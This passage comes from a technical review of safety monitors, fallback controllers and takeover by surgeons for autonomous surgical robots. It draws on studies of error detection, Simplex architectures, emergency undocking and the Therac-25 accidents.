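Accuracy was a bigger problem. The team compared the image model with an expert's labels on 30 frames, making 120 judgements of whether an instrument was present. The model missed an instrument in three of the 61 cases where one was present, which would cause a false warning. It reported an instrument in 11 of the 59 cases where none was present, which would hide a violation. By the definitions in the paper's table, six of the eight errors with the suction tool would suppress a warning, although the team expects that tool's errors to cause too many false warnings. The team suspects the model did worse because its training videos showed a different operation, on the oesophagus.

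The rule was also too simple to distinguish a forgotten instrument from one that nobody was using. The forceps were absent from 19 of the 30 frames, so even a perfect image model would have reported violations in most of them.

A survey of 32 surgeons in the same paper suggests a better rule: an instrument must be visible whenever its energy is on. In the survey, 63% wanted a warning when a heated instrument is switched on out of view, compared with 34% who wanted one when an instrument moves out of view. This rule would produce far fewer alarms, but it needs a signal from the energy supply. The most popular choice, at 81%, was a warning about excessive force on tissue, which the video-based system cannot measure.

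### Comparing the arm with a physical model

The second kind of monitor calculates how the arm should respond to a command and compares this with the joint sensor readings. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, something is wrong with the motor, cable, sensor or software. The da Vinci runs a simple version of this check and gives an error code when a motor has not moved as expected.

A model can also run slightly ahead of the robot, so the monitor can reject a command before the motors carry it out. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) describes an earlier system that simulated the arm in real time to catch sudden jumps, including those caused by attacks on the control software. That system detected unsafe events better than fixed limits on values such as the calculated motor torque.

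The tolerance has to be larger than the model's normal error. On cable-driven arms, this error can be large enough to hide a small fault. The monitor also cannot detect a bad decision. If the policy steers the tip towards a vessel and the arm follows accurately, the sensor readings still match the model's prediction.

### Error detectors for each gesture

The same movement can be correct in one part of a stitch and wrong in another. For example, the robot must open its gripper to put the needle down, but opening it while carrying the needle is a mistake. Yasar and Alemzadeh therefore built a two-stage monitor. One neural network identifies the current gesture, such as pushing the needle through tissue, and a second network, specific to that gesture, checks the robot's movements for errors.

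The detector was tested on 39 recordings of people suturing with a dVRK, and on a simulated block-moving task in which faults were inserted into a RAVEN II robot. The F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Using information about the gesture raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.76 for suturing and from 0.73 to 0.88 for moving blocks.

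However, identifying the gesture takes time. In suturing, the two-stage monitor detected errors 57 milliseconds late on average, whereas a single network without gestures detected them 221 milliseconds early. In the block task, the two-stage monitor was about 1.7 seconds late. The timing also varied by a second or more from one error to the next, so the averages are a poor guide to when any particular alarm will come.

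The monitor performed worst on some very important gestures. For pushing the needle through tissue, its F1 score was 0.45 and its alarms came 2.6 seconds late on average. Its highest F1 score, 0.90, was on two gestures where the usual error was letting the needle holder go out of view.

Newer detectors add video and text descriptions of errors. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.760 on practice tasks and 0.746 on video of real operations, with about 36 milliseconds of computing for each two-second window. These are the best scores in the paper's comparison, but accuracy on the video of real operations was only 62.3%. Together, that accuracy and the F1 score of 0.746 imply that at least 55% of the test windows contained an error. With that many errors, an alarm that was always on would score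 about 0.71, close to the detector's 0.746. The paper reports errors in only about 40% of windows, so the test videos may have been unusual, or the scores may be averages that hide the difference.

These detectors learned from surgeons' mistakes. A policy may fail in other ways, and few recordings of its failures exist.

### Uncertainty alarms in simulated suturing

An uncertainty measure does not need examples of failure. A common method is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of a policy trained from different random starting points, and measure how much the copies disagree. They learn to produce similar outputs on inputs like the training data, but their outputs tend to spread out on out-of-distribution inputs, where nothing in training made them agree.

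Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, combined an ensemble of diffusion policies with a barrier filter. The robot had to bring a needle to an entry point on a suture pad and insert it. All the work took place in a simulator, where a program that knew the exact needle position generated about 100 demonstrations for training. The monitor works in four steps:

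1. Each policy receives the camera image and the arm's joint positions, and predicts the next eight movements.
2. The robot follows the average prediction for four movements before the policies predict again.
3. The system measures how far the predictions spread around the average.
4. A statistical test at the 0.05 level compares this spread with the spread in familiar runs. If the difference is significant, the system labels the situation out of distribution.

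The team created four kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 12 | The needle fell at step 8, and the test flagged it at step 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Alarms throughout the runs |
| Pad moved during the approach | 9 | Uncertainty did not always rise, and the policy followed the pad |
| Pad moved after insertion | 27 | Uncertainty rose sharply, and the test flagged it at about step 70 |

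The alarm for the lost needle came 22 steps late, probably because the pad or the arm hid most of the needle, so the image looked much the same without it. A sensor in the gripper might detect the loss sooner. Moving the pad during the approach did not consistently trigger an alarm, which is reasonable because the training data included many pad positions and the policy could cope with the change.

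The paper does not show how often the monitor would catch a fault or raise a false alarm in a single run. For each disturbance, the team applied the test to the highest uncertainty among all runs at each step. If the test falsely flags 5% of checks in one run, the highest of 12 independent runs would exceed the threshold at about 46% of steps, and the highest of 27 at about 75%.

The robot is meant to hand control to the surgeon after an alarm, but in these experiments the alarms were only displayed. The policy kept running so the team could see what it did next.

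The filter was meant to stop the robot from pulling the needle out violently and tearing the tissue. Once the needle tip entered an ellipsoid around the suture site, the filter had to keep it inside, using the same kind of barrier condition that keeps a tip out of a no-go zone. The simulator could not run the necessary control loop faster than once a second, so the team recorded a path first and applied the filter to it afterwards. The corrected path stayed inside the ellipsoid, but a recording cannot show how the policy would have reacted to the corrections or whether the robot would have got stuck at the boundary. The journal version, *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning Framework for Robotic Suturing* (2026), still relies on a simulator.

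### When disagreement is misleading

An ensemble can disagree when nothing is wrong. Empleo and colleagues give the example of demonstrations that pass an obstacle on either side. Both routes are fine, but the ensemble appears uncertain when its policies choose different ones. Averaging their predictions could send the robot straight at the obstacle.

Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai et al., 2026) tested several monitors on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks, two simulated and two on a real dVRK. A monitor based on disagreement among three policies detected only 32.2% of the failures. In the needle-pickup task, it detected 19 of 20 dropped needles, but none of the 20 runs in which simulated blood obscured the camera or the 20 in which the needle slipped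 in the gripper.

Huang and colleagues' own monitor, FoMo-FD, learns from successful runs which images normally follow the recent images and the robot's commands. It raises an alarm if the real image is too unlikely. With a camera near the instrument's wrist, it caught 95.6% of failures and gave false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%). The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9% because the sample is so small. With a fixed camera further away, the monitor caught only 46.2% of failures.

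The wrist-camera monitor caught 98.7% of the failures the team induced, for example by forcing the gripper open, but only 87.8% of those the policy produced on its own. Testing the monitor only on induced failures would therefore have overstated how well it detects the policy's own failures.

The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. A tip moving at 10 mm/s travels almost 10 mm in that time, so this monitor cannot replace a filter near a vessel. The monitor also took an average of 1.7 seconds to detect a frozen camera. A few lines of code that check whether successive images are identical could detect this sooner, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated checks may be enough for such faults.

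### Hazards that geometry cannot express

Some hazards, such as clipping the wrong duct, depend on what an object is, so limits on position, speed and force cannot catch them. A vision-language model might be able to recognise them from the image and a description of the task.

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to set limits for a general-purpose robot. The model first accepts or refuses the task. If it accepts, it identifies pairs of objects that would be dangerous together and the arrangements to avoid. Other software locates the objects in 3D and builds a risk field around them, and an obstacle-avoidance program corrects the robot's path. The team tested this in simulation and on a real robot, but not in surgery.

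This arrangement keeps the final correction in conventional software, but that software can avoid only the hazards that the model has identified. *HazardArena* (2026) tested robot policies on pairs of similar scenes, one safe and one unsafe, and found that a vision-language safety layer missed hazards that the underlying model did not recognize.

Vision-language models have so far been poor at detecting failures in surgical tasks. Huang and colleagues gave a relatively small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, descriptions of their tasks and possible failures, but no training on them. It caught about 20% of failures with the fixed camera and 18% with the wrist camera, and gave false alarms in 12.5% and 16.2% of successful runs, respectively. Larger models may do better, and most of these failures were slips and misplacements rather than hazards that can only be recognised by interpreting the scene, which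 such models seem best suited to detect.

For now, a vision-language model seems safest when used only to add restrictions. It could add a no-go zone or prompt the surgeon to confirm a step, but the system should never relax a fixed limit because the model detects no hazard.

### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be unusable when the monitor checks many times a second. Suppose a stitch takes one minute and the monitor makes ten checks a second, or 600 in total. At the 0.05 level used in the suturing study, the expected number of false alarms is

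600 × 0.05 = 30 per stitch

if the checks are independent. In practice, successive images are similar, so false alarms tend to cluster. The average number of flagged checks is still 30, but they may form a few long alarms instead of 30 short ones.

To have only one false alarm in ten stitches, the rate per check must be

0.1 / 600 ≈ 0.017%

which is 300 times lower. The cost is more missed faults. If the monitor's score follows a bell curve during normal operation, the threshold has to rise from 1.6 to 3.6 standard deviations above the average. A fault that raises the score by three standard deviations would then trigger an alarm on 28% of checks instead of 91%.

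Waiting for several flagged checks in a row is a simpler way to reduce false alarms. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, three in a row would occur by chance 0.0125% of the time, or about once in 13 stitches. Waiting for three adds only 0.2 seconds of delay. But one misleading reflection could easily last for three images, so real checks are not independent and the true rate would be higher.

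Another solution is to calibrate the threshold on whole runs. Huang and colleagues recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the largest of these as the threshold. This is again conformal prediction, with each run treated as one case. It limits the chance of any false alarm in a new successful run to 5%, however many checks the run contains, but it does not limit the chance of missing a failure. The 5% limit assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs.

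### Alarm fatigue and missed faults

Gogoladze and colleagues warn that surgeons who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. Improving the policy can make this worse. If a monitor with FoMo-FD's measured detection and false-alarm rates were used with a policy that fails in 30% of runs, about 94% of its alarms would be real. If developers improved the policy until it failed in 1% of runs, only about 28% of the alarms from the same monitor would be real. Surgeons would then have good reason to doubt the alarms at a time when failures are rare and unexpected.

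Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the trade-off on a real dVRK that pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. They used an ensemble of five models and found that the amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly, whereas its change over the first step predicted failure well. The system therefore made one decision near the start of each run about whether to call for a human. Across 40 trials, the robot needed help in 21:

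| What the system checked | Unnecessary calls for help | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about position | 4 of 19 (21.1%) | 2 of 21 (9.5%) |
| Disagreement about rotation | 8 of 19 (42.1%) | 2 of 21 (9.5%) |
| Either one | 9 of 19 (47.4%) | 1 of 21 (4.8%) |

Thompson and colleagues measure the harm of a false alarm by the chance that it causes a failure elsewhere, for example by distracting a surgeon who is supervising another robot. Using both checks instead of position alone prevents one failure but adds five interruptions, so by that measure it is worthwhile only if fewer than one in five interruptions causes a failure of similar severity. Nobody has measured that probability in an operating room. An earlier study, *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), also left open how to alert a surgical team safely.

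Which check is more accurate can depend on the task. Thompson and colleagues applied the same thresholds to a two-arm task in which a person controlled one arm. The position check triggered a request for help in seven of ten trials, but the robot needed help in only one. The rotation check, which had been the less accurate of the two with one arm, made no errors.

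## Choosing a fallback and deciding when to switch to it

When a monitor raises an alarm, the fallback controller must take over early enough to prevent harm. The Simplex architecture provides a rule for when to switch. Engineers introduced it to upgrade control software safely while a system was running (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*).

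### How the Simplex architecture works

The design has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the task well, but nobody has verified it. In a surgical robot, this is the learned policy.
- The baseline controller is a simpler fallback. Engineers have proved that it keeps the robot in the safe set, provided that it takes over in one of a known group of states, called the recoverable region.
- The decision module chooses which of the two controls the motors.

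*On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

Suppose the baseline controller for the instrument tip near a vessel simply brakes and holds still. The decision module then repeats four steps:

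1. It receives the policy's next command.
2. It predicts the tip's position and speed after one step of that command.
3. It checks whether the baseline controller could still stop the tip outside the no-go zone from there.
4. If so, it sends the command to the motors. If not, it discards the command and the baseline controller takes over immediately.

The decision module therefore switches while the tip is still outside the zone, because no controller could stop the tip in time if the switch happened at the boundary.

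Unlike a safety filter, Simplex replaces the whole controller. It always has an alternative ready, even when a filter's quadratic program would have no solution. But the switch is abrupt, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid switching back and forth can wear out motors.

The guarantee depends on a verified baseline controller and a correct switching rule. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise much of the Simplex literature for taking both for granted. They also point out that verification methods tend to underestimate the region from which the baseline controller can recover, which causes unnecessary switches. Their own system re-examines the states that triggered a switch and adds them to the region if it can prove that the baseline controller would have recovered from them. A surgical team could do this in simulation before an operation, so that the switching rule stays fixed while the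 robot is in a patient.

### The switching distance

For a baseline controller that brakes, the stopping-distance formula from the hazard analysis gives the recoverable region. Suppose the tip approaches the zone at 30 mm/s, the switch takes 50 milliseconds to have any effect, and the motors can brake at 300 mm/s². The tip travels

30 × 0.05 = 1.5 mm

during the delay, and

30² / (2 × 300) = 1.5 mm

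while braking. The switch must therefore come at least 3 mm before the boundary. The distance grows quickly with speed:

| Approach speed | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/s | 0.5 mm | 0.2 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 20 mm/s | 1.0 mm | 0.7 mm | 1.7 mm |
| 30 mm/s | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm | 3.0 mm |
| 60 mm/s | 3.0 mm | 6.0 mm | 9.0 mm |

These distances are added to the margin for errors in the anatomy. With the 5.5 mm worst-case margin from the earlier example, a tip moving at 30 mm/s would trigger the switch 8.5 mm from the calculated edge of the vessel.

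The delay has to include everything between the dangerous command and the first braking force: reading the sensors, waiting for the next check, starting the baseline controller and waiting for the motors to respond.

If a barrier filter with a gain of 5 is working, this switch should never happen. The filter starts to slow a 30 mm/s approach 6 mm from the zone. At 3 mm it allows only 15 mm/s, and a tip at that speed can stop in about 1.1 mm. A switch near the boundary therefore suggests that the filter has failed or that the arm is not following its commands, which is a good reason not to give control back to the policy automatically.

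The calculation assumes that the zone stays still. The tip stops 150 milliseconds after the decision, including 100 milliseconds of braking from 30 mm/s. Tissue that moves towards the tip at 10 mm/s covers 1.5 mm in that time, and it keeps moving after the tip has stopped. A larger switching distance only delays the contact, so the robot needs a fallback that can retreat.

### Checking each plan instead of the fallback

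Some useful fallback controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. A controller that plans a path back between several organs might be one of them. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking each plan as the fallback controller produces it:

1. The policy proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller makes a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere the robot can stay safely.
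3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and sends the first command to the motors.
4. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

The robot always has a safe plan because it starts with one and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. This safety proof holds even if both controllers are wrong, but it requires the decision module and its model of the robot to be correct.

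Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a decision module that rejected every new plan would be safe. Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem giving conditions under which the policy keeps control throughout. The policy's commands must always leave a way to stay safe, the fallback controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept that plan.

The main test of the Black-Box version used simulated F-16s whose collision avoidance relied on neural networks designed for two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the original system let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while the Black-Box version kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. The required minimum was 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the Black-Box version interfered less with the planned routes. In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle without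 colliding, and the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times.

The requirement that a plan end in a safe state is difficult to meet in surgery. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and that aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. An instrument holding tissue may have no equivalent safe state.

### Giving control back to the policy

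In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stays off until someone switches it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control automatically. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the simulated rover switches to the fallback when an obstacle is about 0.41 m away, and switches back to the advanced controller only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The gap between the two distances keeps the controllers from alternating rapidly. On a model racing car, Musau and colleagues instead returned control after 25 consecutive safe checks, which took 1.25 seconds.

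Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the fallback is in control. In 1,000 test runs of the rover, the original policy made an unrecoverable move in 100, and the retrained policy did so in eight. If a surgical robot's policy were retrained this way during an operation, nobody would have tested the policy that finished it.

Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The device can't remove insulin it has already given, so the fallback turns off the pump. The decision module has to switch early enough that blood sugar won't fall too low with the pump off. The team deliberately undertrained the policy, and the fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs. After the policy was retrained, the fallback was not needed in the remaining 9,600 runs.

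The check for a recoverable state covered only low blood sugar, but a fallback can cause a different harm from the one it prevents. If the pump stayed off for long, the patient's blood sugar would rise too high.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) divides a robot's software into several Simplex modules. The paper's drone had one each for route planning, flight control and the battery, all with their own fallback and decision module. Each Simplex module is easier to verify than the whole system. On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds with the unverified flight controller alone, 24 with the safe one alone and 14 when it switched between them.

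The team then simulated 104 hours of flight. The fallbacks took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent this. The crashes show why the 50 milliseconds in the switching calculation must be a guaranteed maximum and why the fallback needs reserved computing time.

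SOTER does not yet coordinate switches between modules, which a surgical robot would often need. For example, if the instrument module retracts a needle while the camera module freezes, the needle may leave the surgeon's view.

Apart from the artificial pancreas, none of these case studies is medical, and none involves surgery.

### Five fallback actions in surgery

A warehouse robot can usually stop safely. In surgery, whether stopping is safe depends on what the instrument is doing, and the same is true of the alternatives. The examples here come from reasoning about surgical tasks, not from trials:

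| Action | When it is right | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The camera image stops while an empty instrument is in open space | The needle is halfway through tissue that moves with the patient's breathing |
| Retract | An empty gripper is close to a vessel and the way back is clear | The gripper is still holding tissue |
| Release force | The gripper is pulling too hard on the bowel | The gripper is holding a bleeding vessel closed |
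| Finish the step under simple control | A curved needle is almost through the tissue and its position is known | The robot is about to close a clip on the wrong duct |
| Hand over to the surgeon | The source of bleeding is unclear and the surgeon is watching | The tip is moving towards a vessel and the surgeon has looked away |

Freezing the arm is the easiest fallback to program and verify, but it can injure the patient if the tissue moves. If the tissue around a needle shifts by 10 mm while the arm holds the needle rigidly, the needle must slide through the tissue or tear it. If the motors resisted movement only weakly, the needle could move with the tissue. The arm could also sag or drift, so this softer hold needs its own limits.

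Freezing can also harm a patient who is bleeding. If no instrument is controlling the bleeding, the patient keeps losing blood while the robot stands still, and its arms may block access to the patient. *Standardising robotic system setup*, which reports an international expert consensus, warns that staff can't drive the robot's cart away while any arm is attached to its port. They may also need a hexagonal key to open an instrument's jaws by hand. A fallback that locks the arms must still let staff detach them from the ports and open the jaws manually.

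Pulling a curved needle straight back can cut through the tissue around it. Retracting it along the recorded path is safer, but only if the tissue has not moved since the needle went in.

Expert advice on emergency undocking (quickly disconnecting the robot from the patient) shows how much the right action depends on the situation. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, surveyed 52 people who work with surgical robots, mostly surgeons and first assistants. All 40 who voted on the question agreed that an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. In a related vote, all 42 agreed that instruments should come out immediately if the team can't control the bleeding or if the patient's heart or breathing is failing. In less urgent cases, 39 of 41 wanted the team to straighten the instruments and release them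 from the tissue before removing them. The panel gave opinions about what people should do and did not consider automatic fallbacks.

A fallback controller therefore needs inputs that indicate whether the instrument is holding something, whether it is inside tissue and whether it is controlling bleeding. If those inputs come from an image model, the fallback depends on the kind of component that may have just failed. The gripper's angle and motor current can show whether it is probably holding something. The surgeon could press a button to mark an arm that is controlling bleeding as essential. Ryan and colleagues' panel recommends a spoken version, in which the surgeon names the arm and the team repeats aloud that nobody should touch it.

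With this information, a team can choose the action for each stage of a task before the operation. For suturing, the rules might be:

- If the needle is outside the tissue, stop, or back away if a no-go zone is moving closer.
- If the needle is inside the tissue, stop driving it and hold it softly.
- If the surgeon has marked the arm as controlling bleeding, keep its position and grip.
- If the robot can't tell which of these applies, hold softly and call the surgeon.

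The robot should rarely finish the step after an alarm, and only if the alarm gives no reason to doubt the step itself. If a camera freezes when the needle has a few millimetres left to travel, a simple controller could complete the curve using the joint sensors. But if the alarm means the robot may be stitching the wrong tissue, completing the stitch would make the mistake worse.

None of these actions is safe indefinitely. A softly held needle might be acceptable for half a minute but not for ten minutes. The fallback has to keep the patient safe until the surgeon takes over, so its designers need to know how long that takes.

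### How quickly people take over

The closest measurements come from an experiment that used a surgeon's console for driving. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues attached a steering wheel to the arms of a da Vinci console and connected it to a driving simulator. Fifteen volunteers typed text messages with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and the volunteer had to take over. In half of the scenarios the alarm was false because the pedestrian was on the pavement.

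People took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one, nearly all of the three-second warning. Takeover time did not predict collisions, and people did not get faster with practice.

Understanding the situation seemed to matter more. In the last two of the four scenarios, volunteers who correctly answered more questions about their surroundings had fewer collisions. But across all four scenarios, the link was weak and could have been due to chance. The volunteers answered the questions afterwards, so a collision may have affected what they remembered.

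Collisions increased in the second scenario, where the alarm was false but a car was approaching from the other direction. Most collisions in the experiment were with the kerb. Handing control to a distracted person can therefore cause an accident even when the automation is working adequately.

The experiment measured how long volunteers took to look into a console and start steering, but they were not performing surgery. A surgeon would know the instruments better but would also have to work out what each one is holding.

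Average takeover times also hide slow responses. Levendovics and colleagues cite takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers who were not in immediate danger. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a similarly wide range in simulations and advises designers to plan for that range instead of the average. A surgical fallback that is safe for only three seconds would fail if the surgeon needed five seconds to take over.

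People who decide for themselves when to intervene may wait even longer. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a robot exploring an area. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave it more time to solve problems itself. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall. Waiting that long is reasonable with an exploring robot but could be dangerous with one that is pulling on tissue.

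There is less evidence from surgery. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that moved the camera by itself during live surgery. A surgeon with 27 years of experience completed a procedure without anyone taking over the camera, while a procedure by a surgeon with five years of experience required four manual interventions. Each surgeon did only one procedure, so the difference may have little to do with experience. Moving a camera is also less risky than moving a needle.

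The delay is longer if the surgeon has to abandon the robot altogether. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams practised starting chest compressions on a simulated patient during a robotic operation. They took an average of 58 seconds in the first round and 32 seconds in the third. Disconnecting the robot took 21 seconds with a da Vinci and 41 seconds with another system.

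Training helps with other emergencies too. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* cites a study in which 20 simulated emergencies cut the time to convert to open surgery by 55%. Most errors were steps done in the wrong order. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, describes a programme of checklists and training that helped teams complete the critical steps more consistently. In these studies, a surgeon controlled the robot and so already knew what the instruments were doing when the emergency began.

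### Whether to rely on the surgeon

Surgeons can do things that no simple controller can, such as recognise the wrong duct, find the source of unexpected bleeding or decide to abandon the operation. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, notes that surgeons keep the authority to take over in an emergency. Patients want this too. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected their surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the work.

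The main argument against relying on the surgeon is that surgeons react too slowly, and no realistic amount of training will make them fast enough. In 2.8 seconds, a tip moving at 30 mm/s travels 84 mm, which is 28 times the switching distance.

Thompson and colleagues point out that a surgeon who has to decide when to intervene must also watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. Levendovics and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor machines poorly over long periods and tend to trust them too much. A surgeon may therefore be less prepared to intervene when the policy is more reliable.

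The console may make this worse. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* explains that surgeons at the console can't see the patient or the robot's arms clearly, and can become so immersed that they lose track of the rest of the room. Staff at the bedside have a better view, but they can lose concentration when the robot leaves them little to do.

The surgeon should therefore be the second fallback, after an automatic one that acts within milliseconds. The automatic controller should stop the immediate danger and keep the patient safe for at least as long as the slowest plausible takeover by the surgeon. Teams can measure takeover times in simulated emergencies with their own robot. Meanwhile, the display should show why the robot stopped, what each instrument is holding and which arm is controlling any bleeding, because a fast takeover helps little if the surgeon does not understand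 the situation.

The surgeon also needs to be able to override the automatic fallback, as pilots can with the aircraft system that recovered the unconscious F-16 pilot. Hobbs and colleagues list that system's priorities, in order, as doing no harm, not interfering and preventing collisions, and they include the pilot's ability to interrupt a recovery under doing no harm. An override lets the surgeon move a frozen arm that is blocking access to a bleeding vessel. But it also lets a surgeon who has misread the situation undo a correct stop, so the no-go zones and speed limits should stay active unless the surgeon switches them off separately.

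## Keeping the safety layer independent and checking that it works

A filter, a monitor and a fallback controller add little protection if one fault can disable all of them and the policy at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The best-known medical example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that had no learned software.

### What happened with the Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six people massive radiation overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from regulators' files, letters and lawsuit depositions.

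The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment, so a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position could deliver a huge dose. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against such errors. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied on software instead.

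Investigators identified two software faults. In Tyler, Texas, an operator who edited a prescription quickly could leave the beam and the turntable set up for different treatments. In Yakima, Washington, a counter rolled over to zero after 255, and if the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped its check of the turntable. The cause of the first three accidents remains unknown, according to BTW Media.

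The Therac-20 contained the same fault that led to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, but Leveson and Turner note that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Although the two machines differed in other ways, the comparison is unusually direct evidence that an independent safety layer helps.

The Therac-25's dose measurement also failed because the strong beam overwhelmed the radiation sensors, which then indicated a low dose. Any backup that relied on those sensors would have failed at the same time.

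AECL's first safety analysis left out the software. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a small switch and claimed that the repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer, but further overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner suggest the figure may have come from multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks.

In 1987 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective. AECL then added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high, and a sensor that measures the turntable's position. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that an inspection of the software for two other functions found no errors, but the code was so complex that the inspectors had little confidence in it. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not involve the computer.

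Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. In *The Therac-25*, written three decades after the accidents, Leveson found that software still often controls the hardware backups that remain.

For a surgical robot, at least one layer should therefore work even if all the software is wrong. But simple hardware can protect only against hazards that simple sensors can detect, such as the turntable being in the wrong position. It can stop a runaway arm, but like the fixed caps described earlier, it cannot keep a slow-moving instrument out of a blood vessel.

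### Separating the layer from the policy

Complete independence is impossible, because the policy and the safety layer act on the same robot and the same patient. Each technique below deals with some shared faults but leaves others:

| Technique | What it protects against | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Second processor | The policy's computer crashes or overloads | Both processors receive the same wrong data |
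| Hypervisor | The policy's software crashes, overloads or comes under attack | A fault in the shared chip, its power supply or the hypervisor |
| Watchdog timer | The control software hangs | The software keeps running but computes wrong commands |
| Duplicate position sensors | One sensor drifts or breaks | Both sensors have the same fault |
| Brakes that close without power | The power fails | The brakes are worn, or the tissue moves against the locked arm |

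A watchdog timer is a separate circuit that monitors a regular signal and stops the robot when the signal ends. On the RAVEN II research robot, the control software sends this signal to a separate safety processor. Alemzadeh and colleagues explain that if the software crashes, the signal ends and the processor applies the brakes. The software also stops the signal on purpose when it detects too large a motor current. A watchdog can miss some faults, because a program can keep sending the signal while it calculates the wrong position.

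A robot with two position sensors on a joint can detect that one of them is wrong, but not which one. This is enough to trigger a stop, but the robot would need a third sensor to carry on safely. Putting one sensor on the motor and the other on the joint also lets the robot detect a stretched or broken cable between them, which two sensors on the motor would miss.

In a brake that closes without power, a spring presses the brake shut and electricity holds it open. The arm therefore stops during a power cut without relying on any computer. As with any freeze, staff need a way to release the arm by hand.

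A hypervisor is a small program that divides one computer into several virtual machines and controls what each can use. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used one to run a neural network and its safety monitor on the same chip. The network ran under Linux in one virtual machine. The other contained the monitor, a simple backup controller and the only connection to the motors, so the network could not move anything without going through that second machine.

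The first test of this design used a motor-driven pendulum that had to stay upright. When someone pushed the pendulum and the network began to lose control, the monitor switched to the backup controller, which steadied the pendulum before control returned to the network. In 10,000 measurements, sending data to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest response nearly filled the four-millisecond control cycle. The monitor also checks whether a new command has arrived, so it can switch to the backup if the network is late.

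The guarantee for the pendulum is incomplete because the monitor does not predict the next state before it accepts a command. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that it should, but they left this step out to save computing time and because the problem it prevents never occurred in their experiments.

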